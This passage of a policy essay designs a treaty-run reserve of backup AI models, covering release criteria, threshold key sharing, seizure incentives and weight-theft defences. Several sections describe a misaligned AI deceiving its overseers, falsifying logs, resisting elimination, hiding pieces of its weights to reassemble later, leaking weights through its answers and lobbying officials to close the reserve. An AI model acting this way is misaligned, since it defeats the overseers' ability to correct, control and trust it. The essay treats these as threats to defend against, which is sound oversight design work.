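Fixed criteria prevent that kind of deadlock, but a party can cause the event that meets them. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, arranges emergency operators for companies that run domain endings. Only ICANN can declare the emergency. According to the British emergency operator Nominet, a domain ending qualifies if the service that finds its websites is down for four hours in a week. In 2017 ICANN used the scheme for .wed, an ending for wedding websites whose owner had lost its technical supplier, officially because the lookup service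 for domain owners had failed. *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* (Murphy, 2017) reported, citing several unnamed sources, that somebody had deliberately switched off this service to meet the criterion, because losing it would do the least harm. ICANN had known in advance that the supplier was leaving.

That was sensible enough for about forty domain names, when everyone wanted the transfer, but B could do the same to one of its own power grids for worse reasons.

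Release criteria can also fail because nobody can measure whether they have been met. Madhav and colleagues note that poor countries, which most need epidemic money, often lack the laboratories to confirm cases. Similarly, if the successor runs the monitoring equipment, that equipment could stop working when the successor fails, leaving no evidence of the failure. The custodian should therefore have its own simple meters at the listed hospitals, waterworks and grid stations.

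Fixed criteria suit outages and corruption because both can be measured. Suspected misalignment requires judgement, so a panel of, say, five specialists from countries outside the race should decide those cases by majority vote. A and B would present evidence but have no vote. The custodian should offer both powers the same tools and models at the same time. This would reduce the reward for a false claim, because B would gain no lead over A by asking.

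### Weighing the evidence

Most alarms about the successor's aims could be false even if the tests are fairly good. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the successor is misaligned, and a test detects misalignment 80 per cent of the time but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound systems. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the successor really is misaligned is

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14 per cent

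A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise this to about 72 per cent. These inputs are invented, and two tests are rarely independent, especially if the teams use similar methods. But the calculation shows why the treaty should call for two teams, and why the first step after an alarm has to be one that everybody can accept even if the alarm turns out to be false.

The successor must have no part in certifying its own failure. A sound successor and a misaligned one that wanted to keep running would both report that they were sound, so the answer would not help the panel tell them apart. The answer might also do harm, because an AI system under containment may use persuasion and deception to avoid being eliminated, as Gruetzemacher warns. An admission of fault would be a good reason to start an inquiry but should not count as proof, because a misaligned system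 might have its own reasons for wanting the reserve opened.

This is hard in practice, because by the third year the successor may translate the panel's documents, summarise its evidence and connect its calls. Panel members should meet in person, work from original records and use only software from before the successor went into service. They can examine the successor's logs, but should check them against copies recorded at the time by separate equipment, since a system that falsifies its logs can make an inquiry look inconclusive.

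### Splitting a key

Once the custodian approves a release, someone has to unlock the files. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", which means keeping a model's weights encrypted and unusable until an oversight body grants a key. The paper treats this as a way to delay or control deployment, not as complete protection.

A decryption key is a long number. If one person keeps the only copy, an accident could destroy it. Giving copies to seven people reduces that risk but gives a thief seven chances to steal the key. Mechanical locks could address both problems, but clumsily. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet but no five can. It takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Even a cabinet that any four of seven people can open needs 35 locks and 20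 keys per person.

Shamir's alternative, threshold secret sharing, splits the key into *n* shares. Any *k* of them rebuild it, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The simplest useful case needs two shares. Suppose the secret is 42. The custodian picks a random number, say 17, and draws the line

q(x) = 42 + 17x

The first three holders receive the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the secret, 42, as its height at zero. One holder alone can't rule out any secret, because a line from any starting height can pass through a single point.

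To require four shares, the custodian uses a curve with three random numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, where *S* is the secret:

q(x) = S + ax + bx² + cx³

Each of seven holders receives one value, from q(1) to q(7). Any four of these points determine the curve and therefore *S*, but with only three, every possible *S* still fits some curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that someone with three shares knows no more about the secret than someone with none.

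The custodian can also replace all the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve that starts at the same height. Old and new shares do not work together, so a thief who steals two this year and two next year cannot rebuild the key. But anyone who sees the rebuilt key can keep it, so the holders should combine their shares inside a sealed device that unlocks the files and then erases the key.

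### The internet's root key

A threshold scheme already protects the backup of the root key for the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as those of websites into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged a DNS answer, and the chain of signatures leads back to this single key.

IANA runs the internet's central registries. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of seven people to combine their shares of the key that protects the backup of the root key. All seven must be independent of the companies that operate the system and must prove once a year that they still have their shares. For routine use of the root key, any three of seven other people, called crypto officers, unlock the equipment at a ceremony, using credentials kept on site. IANA only has to be able to hold a ceremony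 at thirty days' notice, which would be much too slow for the reserve.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists recovery holders from six countries, including China and the United States. Three have served since 2010. Another, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021, and the list shows his replacement starting only in 2022. The scheme can work with one vacancy, but a treaty should name substitutes in advance.

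IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the boxes that contain the credentials, while filming themselves, if time is short and too few of the crypto officers who hold the keys are available. This keeps the internet's signatures valid, but it also lets the operator bypass the officers. An AI reserve should not allow this, so the holders should keep their shares away from the building.

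If the recovery holders are unavailable, IANA can create and publish a temporary new root key. A new key wouldn't help the reserve, because it can't open files locked with the old one. If unlocking the models requires five of seven shares, permanently losing three would make the models inaccessible.

Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the main association of academic cryptographers had to void its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key, all three parts were needed to decrypt the results, and one trustee had lost his. For the new vote, the association required only two of the three parts.

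### Seven holders and two kinds of error

Suppose each of the seven holders in the running example has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency, independently of the others. A five-share rule works if no more than two are missing:

0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.974

Suppose also that a thief has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each holder. The same method gives the chance of corrupting enough of them to open the reserve.

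| Shares needed | Enough holders available | Enough holders corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.98% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 0.018% |
| 6 | 85.0% | 0.00064% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 0.00001% |

Requiring four shares instead of five reduces the chance of being locked out from about 1 in 39 to 1 in 367, but raises the chance of a corrupt release from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 367. The two risks are equal under the four-share rule because it takes four holders to open the reserve and four to keep it shut.

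But the holders' absences are unlikely to be independent. If the successor's failure stops telephones and flights, it could cut off all seven at once. With a 10 per cent chance of that, in addition to their separate absences, a five-share rule would work 87.7 per cent of the time and a four-share rule 89.8 per cent. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, so the custodian would do better to give the holders radios and travel arrangements that do not depend on the successor.

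### When the holders take sides

Holders who obey a government cause more trouble than holders who are absent. Suppose three of the seven holders obey government A, three obey government B and one is neutral. If a release requires five shares, either bloc can block it, because only four holders remain without that bloc. If it requires four, one bloc and the neutral holder can open the reserve over the other bloc's objection, so the neutral holder decides when the blocs disagree, and both governments know who that person is.

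No party to an AI treaty should be able to remove a key holder on its own. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal shows how unpleasant a neutral member's position can be. Each country appointed three of the nine judges, and the three from other countries included Nils Mangård of Sweden. *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1985) concerns a claim in January 1982 that a state could disqualify him on its own authority for lack of neutrality. He remained on the tribunal, and in 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked him.

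Adding neutral holders spreads each power's pressure over more holders. The next table gives B's chance of forcing an unjustified release against A's wishes, and A's chance of blocking a justified one. It assumes that each power's own holders always obey it, that each power has a 10 per cent chance of controlling any given neutral holder, and that the neutral holders otherwise do the right thing.

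| Holders for A, B and neither | Four shares: B forces a release | Four shares: A blocks | Five shares: B forces a release | Five shares: A blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 2, 2 and 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 1, 1 and 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.046% | 8.1% |

The last arrangement is the best if A and B will accept it, but they might not, because each would give up its veto. The five neutral holders also need different nationalities and employers, or one threat might work on all of them.

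The holders should confirm that the order is genuine, that the panel voted for it, and that nobody is coercing the custodian. If any of this is false, they should refuse. They should not decide again whether the successor has failed. If they did, A could lose before the panel and then lobby seven more people.

### Opening in stages

The custodian can lock each part of the reserve with a different key and give every holder a share of each key. If a single key opened the whole reserve, holders would have to decide whether to release its most dangerous models every time someone requested any part of it.

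| Stage | What opens | Who approves it | Shares | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The older model that both powers have examined, on isolated machines | Head of the custodian | 3 | One day |
| Essential services | Narrow tools for listed hospitals, waterworks and grids | Head of the custodian for a measured outage or corruption; otherwise the panel | 3 | Hours |
| Full use | The older model for general work; the last separate models only if the treaty includes them | The panel | 4, or 5 for the last separate models | Days |

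Three shares are enough to open the diagnosis and essential services stages because delay is a greater danger there than a corrupt release. If A and B each controlled three holders, either could open those stages alone and neither could block them. A corrupt release would give a thief access to narrow tools and a well-known older model, which are worth much less than the last separate models.

The stages resemble two kinds of emergency measure that Gruetzemacher distinguishes. Circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, act automatically, reset quickly and suit accidents. If an AI system is working against people, he recommends deliberate steps that stay in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Essential services can start almost automatically, while full use needs a deliberate decision.

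In an outage, the custodian can supply the narrow tools at once, without diagnosing the cause, and then a clean copy of the successor, which takes four shares to unlock. If anyone has credibly alleged misalignment, that copy must stay locked because it might have the same fault.

When B reports that the successor is misleading its overseers, the head of the custodian opens the diagnosis stage within a day, even if A objects. Two teams try to reproduce B's evidence. If both fail, diagnosis ends and B gets only the result. If both succeed, the panel can move the listed services in both countries to the narrow tools and approve full use once A and B have switched the successor off. A misaligned system left running could interfere with its replacement.

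If one team succeeds and the other fails, the panel should keep the last separate models locked, move the most critical services to the narrow tools as a precaution, and order a third test. This may leave B relying for another few days on a system it distrusts, so the treaty should let B switch the successor off on its own territory instead of waiting.

If the panel cannot meet or agree, the treaty should let diagnosis and essential services continue by default, but never full use. This risks some delay in exchange for making it useless to kidnap or bribe the panel.

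### Rehearsing the decision

The quarterly test runs described earlier check the machines, but the people need practice too. Once a year, the custodian should call all seven holders without warning, using no equipment that depends on the successor, and have them unlock a dummy file with dummy shares. This tests whether the holders can be reached, and using dummy shares avoids exposing the real key. Some of the orders to unlock the file should be forged, to see whether anyone refuses.

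The panel could practise on small AI models, some with planted faults and some without, without being told which were which. Over several years, the results would give a rough estimate of how often the panel misses a fault and how often it reports one that isn't there. A and B could then argue about these figures before a crisis. The estimate would probably understate the panel's errors, since a real successor would be much more capable than any practice model.

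### Closing the reserve

Emergencies are easier to declare than to end. ICANN hopes to end an emergency within twelve months, but its *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* allows one to continue for as long as necessary. Madhav and colleagues note that health authorities have a firmer rule for Ebola, under which an outbreak typically ends after 42 days without a new linked case. A similar rule could close the reserve after an outage once the successor has supplied every listed service for, say, thirty days.

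Thirty days without an incident would prove very little about a misaligned successor. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI system might hide pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices and reassemble itself when the news suggests that restrictions are ending. The panel should allow the successor back only after the cause of the misalignment has been found, both test teams have checked the repair, and a search for copies has been completed. If nobody can find the cause, A and B need a different successor, and the treaty has to give them a lawful way to build one.

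Full use should expire every thirty days unless the panel renews it, so that B can't keep its old models by stalling. Essential services, such as those a hospital depends on, should continue until they are replaced, even if the panel misses a vote. Wherever possible, the custodian should run the general models on its own machines and let users connect to them, because it couldn't take the models back once users had copies.

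After the reserve closes, the custodian should encrypt the models with new keys, distribute new key shares and destroy the old ones. IANA destroys a retired root key at the next ceremony after a thirty-day waiting period. A treaty also has to settle whether a second breakdown a week later counts as the same emergency. Insurers and owners fought in court over whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center were one event or two. The cautious rule is to reopen the reserve for essential services immediately under the old decision and require a new decision for full use.

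## Reducing the incentive to seize the reserve

A release rule binds only the people who follow it. A government could also send soldiers to the site, recruit one of the engineers or break in over a network, and the reserve's own existence might be what tempts it to. The argument that a reserve invites seizure has four premises:

1. A and B have given up their own most capable systems.
2. The reserve is therefore the strongest AI capacity outside the shared successor.
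3. It sits in one place, or a few, that everybody knows about.
4. Whoever takes it first gains a decisive lead.

If all of these are true, A has reason to seize the reserve and to do so before B does, and B can work this out too. The reserve, meant to make disarmament bearable, would then give both powers something to fight over.

### How far the premises hold

The more fully A and B disarm under the treaty, the more either would gain by stealing the reserve. If both have honestly given up their old systems, the reserve is the only place where either can get one back, whereas neither would gain much if both had secretly kept copies. Both powers still own huge data centres and could run a stolen model at home, unless the successor controls those data centres and refuses to cooperate.

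A reserve that held the last separate models would be the strongest capacity outside the successor, at least in the early years. A stock of narrow tools and an older, well-known model probably would not be, since companies or countries outside the settlement may have something better.

The clean copies of the successor would also be a target, though they are easy to overlook because they are kept for ordinary outages. A stored copy is an inert file, so it can't notice and report tampering as a running successor can, and a thief could retrain it to serve one government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and redistribute the result. The stored copies may therefore be the most valuable items in the building. That is a good reason to require five key shares instead of four to unlock them, even if recovery from an outage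 takes a little longer.

Drafters can choose how many sites hold the reserve. Models are much easier to spread across sites than hardware, because copying a file costs little and building another data centre costs a great deal.

The claim that seizing the reserve would give a decisive lead is weak while the successor works. A thief who started up A's old model would have a weaker system than the one both countries already use, and the successor monitors for such violations. The thief would gain a lead only if the successor failed or people switched it off. The reserve would be most valuable in those few days, when telephones, power and guards are also least reliable.

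Even then, if A copies a model file, the custodian can release the same model to B, and A's lead lasts only until B has the model running. To keep the lead, A would have to destroy every other copy or seize the hardware that B needs. The argument is therefore strongest against a reserve that keeps the last separate models and all its chips at a single site.

### When seizure pays

A government deciding whether to seize the reserve can compare what it might gain with what the attempt would cost. Seizure pays when

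chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose the reserve is worth 100 to A, in arbitrary units, and A would lose 10 by trying to seize it, including losses from the likely retaliation. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than the loss. With a 2 per cent chance, it is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and A should leave the reserve alone. In this example, imperfect defences are enough if they keep the chance of success below 10 per cent.

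But the gain from seizing the reserve can rise suddenly. If the successor failed and the reserve became worth 1,000 to A, the attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success would have an expected value of 20, enough to make it worthwhile. Guards and locks that deter theft in normal times may be too weak in an emergency, so the custodian should plan to strengthen them as soon as anyone asks for a release.

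Fear can tip the balance too. Suppose A's chance of success is 8 per cent, so that an attempt is worth 8 and does not pay. A then comes to believe that there is a 30 per cent chance of B taking the reserve, which would cost A 100, and that A's own success would prevent this. The attempt is now worth

0.08 × (100 + 0.3 × 100) = 10.4

and A has a reason to go ahead, although the reserve is worth no more to it than before. The extra term counts only if A's seizure would actually stop B's. Copying a file at one site does not stop B from copying it at another, so keeping the models at several sites removes much of this reason to hurry. It remains for the chips, because only one party can hold them.

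Published figures allow a rough comparison between the cost of stealing a model and the cost of training one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, describes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028. For a country outside the settlement, which is free to train its own models, stealing one for $1 billion would be cheaper if the chance of success were above about 15 per cent, ignoring any punishment.

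This temptation would fade quickly. If training costs fell sixfold a year, in line with the improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, the country could train an equivalent of the stored model for $1.1 billion after one year and for less than $200 million after two. Training a model would then be cheaper than stealing one. The temptation would last longer for A and B, because they have promised not to train.

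### The nuclear answers

American planners faced a similar problem in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the world's dangerous nuclear plants and stocks. Some of these would have to be in countries that might one day want to use them to make bombs. The report admitted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country it was in, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token".

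The report proposed to deny any lasting advantage to a country that seized the Authority's plants and stocks. The Authority's charter would include a plan for spreading them among nations to keep a strategic balance, so if one country seized those on its own soil, other countries would have similar ones on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as was practical, and dilute them where it could so that nobody could use them in a weapon without further work. The report estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would give other countries an unmistakable warning, and they could use that time to prepare.

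But the balance was to come late. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured its American readers that the existing facilities would stay in the United States throughout the transition, leaving the country well placed if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union had little reason to find this comforting. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, the attempt failed and an arms race followed. So nobody has tested strategic balance. A and B could at least avoid the timing problem by opening all the reserve's sites on the same day.

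In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) asked the nuclear powers to contribute material to a bank held by an international agency. He promised that scientists' ingenuity would make the bank "essentially immune to surprise seizure", but did not explain how. His promise covered only surprise, so like the planners of 1946, he could accept that a determined host might take the material as long as everyone else had warning.

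Article IX of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to distribute the special fissionable material it stores so that no large amount is concentrated in one country or region. The Statute's definition of that material includes all enriched uranium, even the low-enriched uranium used in power plants. The fuel bank stores all 90 tonnes of its uranium at one factory in Kazakhstan, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the rule, although the Statute doesn't define a large amount. The risk is tolerable because a thief would have to enrich the uranium further to make a weapon, and the IAEA classes it as "indirect use material".

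### From a year to an hour

Iraq's attempt to divert safeguarded uranium suggests how long a host might need to turn seized material into a weapon. In August 1990, the month it invaded Kuwait, Iraq's government ordered scientists to recover highly enriched uranium, then under IAEA safeguards, from research reactors that France and Russia had supplied. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq could have extracted about 25 kilograms and had enough for one low-yield weapon by the end of 1991, about sixteen months after the order. Coalition bombing disrupted the work, though the coalition did not know about it.

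The Iraqis had also planned around the inspectors. According to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, they intended to divert the uranium after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990, presumably because the next visit would then be furthest away. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines the safeguards term "detection time" as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Detection is useful only if this time is shorter than the time the thief needs to make a weapon.

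A stolen AI model leaves almost no such time. The 4-terabyte model described earlier would take

4,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a second = 4,000 seconds

to copy onto a fast portable drive, or about 67 minutes. A thief with enough chips and the right software ready could be using it the same day. No schedule of visits could catch this in time.

A theft of model weights might also go undetected, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights up to December 2025. That could mean that the companies' defences are good, or that nobody noticed the thefts.

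Encryption can restore some of the delay, and is the nearest AI equivalent to diluting uranium. A thief with an encrypted file still has to obtain shares of the key from several holders, which could take months. If the custodian notices the theft, it should encrypt the remaining copies with a new key and have the holders destroy all their old shares. The thief can then never decrypt the stolen file, unless they have already collected enough shares. Issuing new shares of the same key would not be enough, because that key would still decrypt the stolen file.

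Encryption protects the reserve much better while it is sealed than after a release begins, when the models have to run unencrypted somewhere and send answers to users. The more data the site can send to users, the faster a thief could steal the models through the same connection. If half a million people use the reserve at once and each receives 30 bytes of text a second, or about five words, the site sends out 15 megabytes a second. A thief who secretly replaced all this text with pieces of the model could extract the 4 terabytes in about three days.

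*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against a less obvious version of this theft, in which a compromised server hides the weights inside normal-looking answers. A separate, trusted computer reruns the model with the same random starting number and checks whether it would have chosen the same words. Small differences between machines still let a thief hide a little data. The researchers estimate that a 1-terabyte model, on a system sending out 1,000 gigabytes a day, could leak in about a day without the check and would take more than 200 days with it. The same slowdown would stretch the three days in the example to about twenty months, much longer than most emergencies. However, the largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, and the method does not help if the model has learned to reveal its own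 weights.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend a blunter measure, a physical limit on how much data can leave the rooms that hold the weights. Leaking the model through a connection with just enough capacity to serve 500 people would take more than eight years. Such a limit suits the diagnosis stage, when a few specialists examine an older model, but it would make full use by a whole country impossible.

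### One site or several

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a small number of sites, with security that another party can check, because monitoring how people use a model means monitoring every running copy. For a reserve, the number of sites also affects the risk of theft. Suppose each site with a full copy has a 2 per cent chance of theft each year, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance that a thief succeeds somewhere is

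1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

a year, and about 64 per cent over ten years. A single site would have an 18 per cent chance over the same decade. On the other hand, a fire or a missile at a single site could destroy the whole reserve, while five sites would almost certainly not all be lost in the same year.

The custodian can avoid most of this dilemma by dividing each model among the five sites, using the same threshold method as for the keys, so that any three pieces are enough to rebuild it. The next table compares the options, assuming each site also has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed each year.

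| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets a full copy | Yearly chance of losing the model |
|---|---|---|
| One site with a full copy | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Five sites with full copies | 1 in 10 | 1 in 300 million |
| Five sites with pieces, any three of which are enough | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

These odds are too optimistic because real sites share weaknesses. If all five use the same brand of lock or the same contractor, one flaw could expose them all. But dividing the models would still be much safer than either alternative.

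It also slows a release. Under the draft standard, any transfer too large for the permitted line must travel on encrypted drives, so a courier would have to fly the pieces to the place where the model will run. A day's delay is acceptable for general models, because the release rule allows days to open them. The narrow tools should stay as full copies near the people who need them, because a hospital could not wait a day and few thieves would want a program that balances a power grid.

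Strategic balance would work differently for models and chips. If countries A and B each hosted a full copy of the models and A seized its copy, B could respond by seizing its own, much as the planners of 1946 intended. But B would first have to notice the theft, and it might not. If A's site held only one piece of each model, A could not run what it seized. Chips are more like the nuclear plants in the 1946 plan. Nobody can copy them, their removal is easy to see, and if A took the 6,400 at one of five sites, 25,600 would remain at the other four.

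### Locks, weaker contents and inspection

Keeping weights and compute in different countries is a simple precaution, since neither host could run a model with what it held. This protects well against a small country with few data centres but does little against A, which could run a stolen model on its own machines.

Hardware locks are meant to stop chips from working without permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires, and another in which thousands of tiny circuits each shut down part of the chip unless someone renews their authorisation. Both still need research. A reserve would ideally have a lock that opens only when several governments approve, but no prototype of one exists. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years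 to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A reserve could avoid most of the second delay because it needs only its own chips.

A state that holds the chips could also use a specialised laboratory to open them, probe their circuits and rewire them. The paper considers this impractical for thousands of chips, which is reassuring if the aim is to stop a country from using a stolen data centre, but much less so if the aim is to protect a stored model. One running copy in the earlier example needs about 32 chips, and if each contained the key to the weights, the thief might need to break into only one. The chips should therefore contain no key until a release begins.

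Even then, Thiergart and colleagues note, the makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to withstand physical attacks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a state poses a more serious danger if it plants a weakness in a whole production run before delivery. A custodian could hardly avoid buying from A's or B's suppliers, so it should at least buy from both and let each side's engineers test samples of the other's chips.

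Stocking the reserve with less capable systems needs no new technology and reduces the gain for every possible thief. If A values a reserve of narrow tools and an older model at 20 instead of 100, even a 20 per cent chance of success is worth only 4, less than half of what the attempt costs. The reserve could then do less in an emergency, but this still seems the best single remedy, especially for the first few years. The *International AI Safety Report* expects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years, and Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for protection against the most capable states only by 2028 or 2029. A treaty that came into force sooner should keep the last separate models out of the reserve at least until then.

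Physical inspection is also possible now. Since copying can take as little as an hour, inspectors would have to be there constantly, with seals and cameras that report separately to A, B and the custodian. They cannot stop an army, but they can make it very difficult to copy the models secretly, so that a thief has to break in openly and set off the alarm that the 1946 plan relied on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard for chips, which should show evidence of tampering even if they cannot prevent it. Inspectors could also steal the models, so they should check seals and logs and never handle the drives.

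A treaty could also provide for a matching release. If A seized a model, B would immediately become entitled to the same one from another site, and if H seized it, both A and B would. A's lead would then last for days at most, so it would gain much less from the seizure. But B might stage a break-in to get its old models back, so inspectors from outside the race should have to confirm the physical evidence before anyone opens a second site.

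### Who might try

H has the easiest access to the reserve because its police are already at the gate and the agency's guards could not hold out for long against its army. The custody disputes described earlier suggest that H would more likely begin with a court order or a sudden safety inspection. Either way, it should find encrypted pieces of the models, locked chips, and no one on its territory who holds the keys.

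A switch that erases one site when its guards report an attack would be the equivalent of the kill switches in Forethought's plan. Erasing a site is acceptable if four others survive, but if the reserve had only one site, an attacker could destroy the whole reserve by triggering the switch. A and B should not have the switch, because either could use it to erase the other's backup just before breaking the treaty.

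A depositor has little need to steal its own model. A could keep a secret copy before handing over the official one, which would be easier and safer than a raid. Security at the site cannot prevent that, so the only protection is the inspectors who verify that A has retired its systems. A might still want to steal B's model, to study it or find weaknesses. It might also want to destroy the reserve so that B would have nothing to fall back on. Protection against theft does not prevent destruction, which is another reason to have several sites.

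Insiders are probably the most likely thieves in ordinary times. Suppose the custodian has 40 engineers with access, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance in any year of being willing to steal, whether for money, under threat or out of loyalty to a government. The chance that at least one of them would is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If nobody may enter the store alone, a theft requires at least two people. The chance that two or more of the 40 staff are willing is about 1.7 per cent, and they would also have to find each other and share a shift. This estimate assumes that staff act independently, but an intelligence service would try to recruit a pair.

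Vetting staff is harder for an international agency than for a company or a government. Thiergart and colleagues want two-person rules and intensive monitoring, but leave open whether private employers can vet people well enough without a government's help. An international agency has no security service. If it asked A's security service to check its staff, A would learn whom to approach. Services from two or three countries outside the race could each check every candidate. This would be slow, but no single government would control the whole process.

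Outsiders, such as a third state or a criminal group, would most likely try to break in over the network first. A sealed reserve doesn't need a network connection, so they would have to recruit an insider or wait for a release, when the connection to users opens.

The successor is the hardest of these thieves to plan for. AI systems have already broken into other organisations' computers without permission. In one incident, METR, an outside evaluator, found that about 700 AI agents had joined an attack on another company (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A misaligned successor would have little use for the old models but a strong motive to destroy or alter them, because nothing else could replace it. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against states to work against it too,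 but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

With no network connection to the store, the successor would have to act indirectly. It might bribe an engineer, or ruin the cooling by causing a fault in the local power supply. It might also persuade A and B to close the reserve lawfully by arguing that a reserve invites seizure. After ten years without incident, many officials would find that argument sensible even if it came from a machine. The treaty should therefore require a year's notice before anyone closes the reserve or removes a model, and require that people debate the decision using papers the successor did not help write.

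## Comparing the reserve with other arrangements

A and B have to decide whether to build a reserve before they can argue about closing it. A simple calculation can help them see where they disagree, although its numbers are all invented.

### A rough test

Suppose that over the treaty's first ten years there is a 5 per cent chance that the successor fails in a way the reserve could answer. Suppose the reserve then has a 40 per cent chance of working, and that it would avert a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. The expected benefit is

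0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2

Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance of seizure over the same ten years, and that a seizure would do harm of 150. The expected cost is

0.01 × 150 = 1.5

The reserve is worth having if ten years of upkeep cost less than 0.5. But if the chance of seizure doubles to 2 per cent, the expected loss from seizure rises to 3, and A and B should refuse the reserve even if it is free. The break-even seizure risk is about 1.3 per cent. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, the reserve has to work at least 30 per cent of the time to be worth having.

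A and B should repeat the calculation for each thing they might store. Suppose the narrow tools for hospitals and power grids provide 1.2 of the benefit of 2, while the general models account for nearly all the risk of seizure. The general models then bring a benefit of 0.8 and an expected loss of about 1.5, so they fail the test even though the reserve as a whole passes. A and B could then each keep the tools at home and store no general models.

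Nobody can now estimate most of these inputs. Engineers can price the upkeep, and the yearly exercises would give some evidence of whether the reserve works in an ordinary outage. But no shared successor has ever run, so there is no record of how often one fails or how often people notice in time to switch it off. The chance of seizure depends on what governments will want in a future crisis, and the harm depends on how far ahead a stolen model would put the thief then. Reasonable people could put the risk of seizure anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and the calculation gives opposite results at those two values. Officials can still use it to find out whether they disagree about guards, engineering or each other's intentions, but it can't settle the question.

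### Three alternatives

Passing this test shows only that a reserve is better than nothing. A and B also have to compare it with other ways of preparing for a failure.

The two powers could each keep their last separate models in a sealed vault on their own soil, watched by the other side's inspectors. Recovery would be quick, because A's engineers know A's model and nobody has to assemble seven key holders. Neither power would have to run a model it distrusts. But A could break its own seal and have the model running the same day, and the inspectors could only report it. B could do the same in reply, which would deter A somewhat, but A's old systems were months ahead of B's, so A would regain the lead if both broke their seals. Requiring the other power's consent to open a vault would prevent this, but it would give each side the same veto as joint custody. Countries outside the race that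 had come to rely on the successor would get nothing.

A and B could instead share only computing hardware, which would leave no model to steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes limits on the connections between chips that would stop a buyer from joining them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes fixed groupings of chips for a similar purpose. A group of 32 chips that could communicate only with one another could run the four-terabyte model in the earlier example but would be far too small to train its replacement. In normal years, A and B could use the hardware for medical research, which would pay for part of its upkeep and reveal faults sooner than leaving it idle. But sharing only hardware would still give an advantage to a power that had secretly kept a model, so this option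 makes sense only if some openly published model is good enough for essential work.

The last option is to store no AI and pay people to maintain the skills to work without it. Hospitals would keep paper procedures, and grid operators would practise manual control. A manual fallback shares no hidden faults with the successor, and nobody can steal it. But it covers only what people can still do by hand, and everything else would have to wait months for new data centres and models.

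| Arrangement | Speed of recovery | Risk of seizure | Temptation to defect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral reserve | Hours for narrow tools, days for general models | Moderate, and highest during an emergency | Moderate | High |
| Sealed national backups | Hours to days | Low from outsiders, but each power can open its own | High | Low to moderate |
| Shared compute without models | Days if a usable model exists, otherwise months | Low, and easy to notice | High for a power that has hidden a model | High, less any useful work |
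| No AI backup | At once for manual work, months for the rest | None | High, because a hidden copy would be the only backup | Moderate, mostly for training staff |

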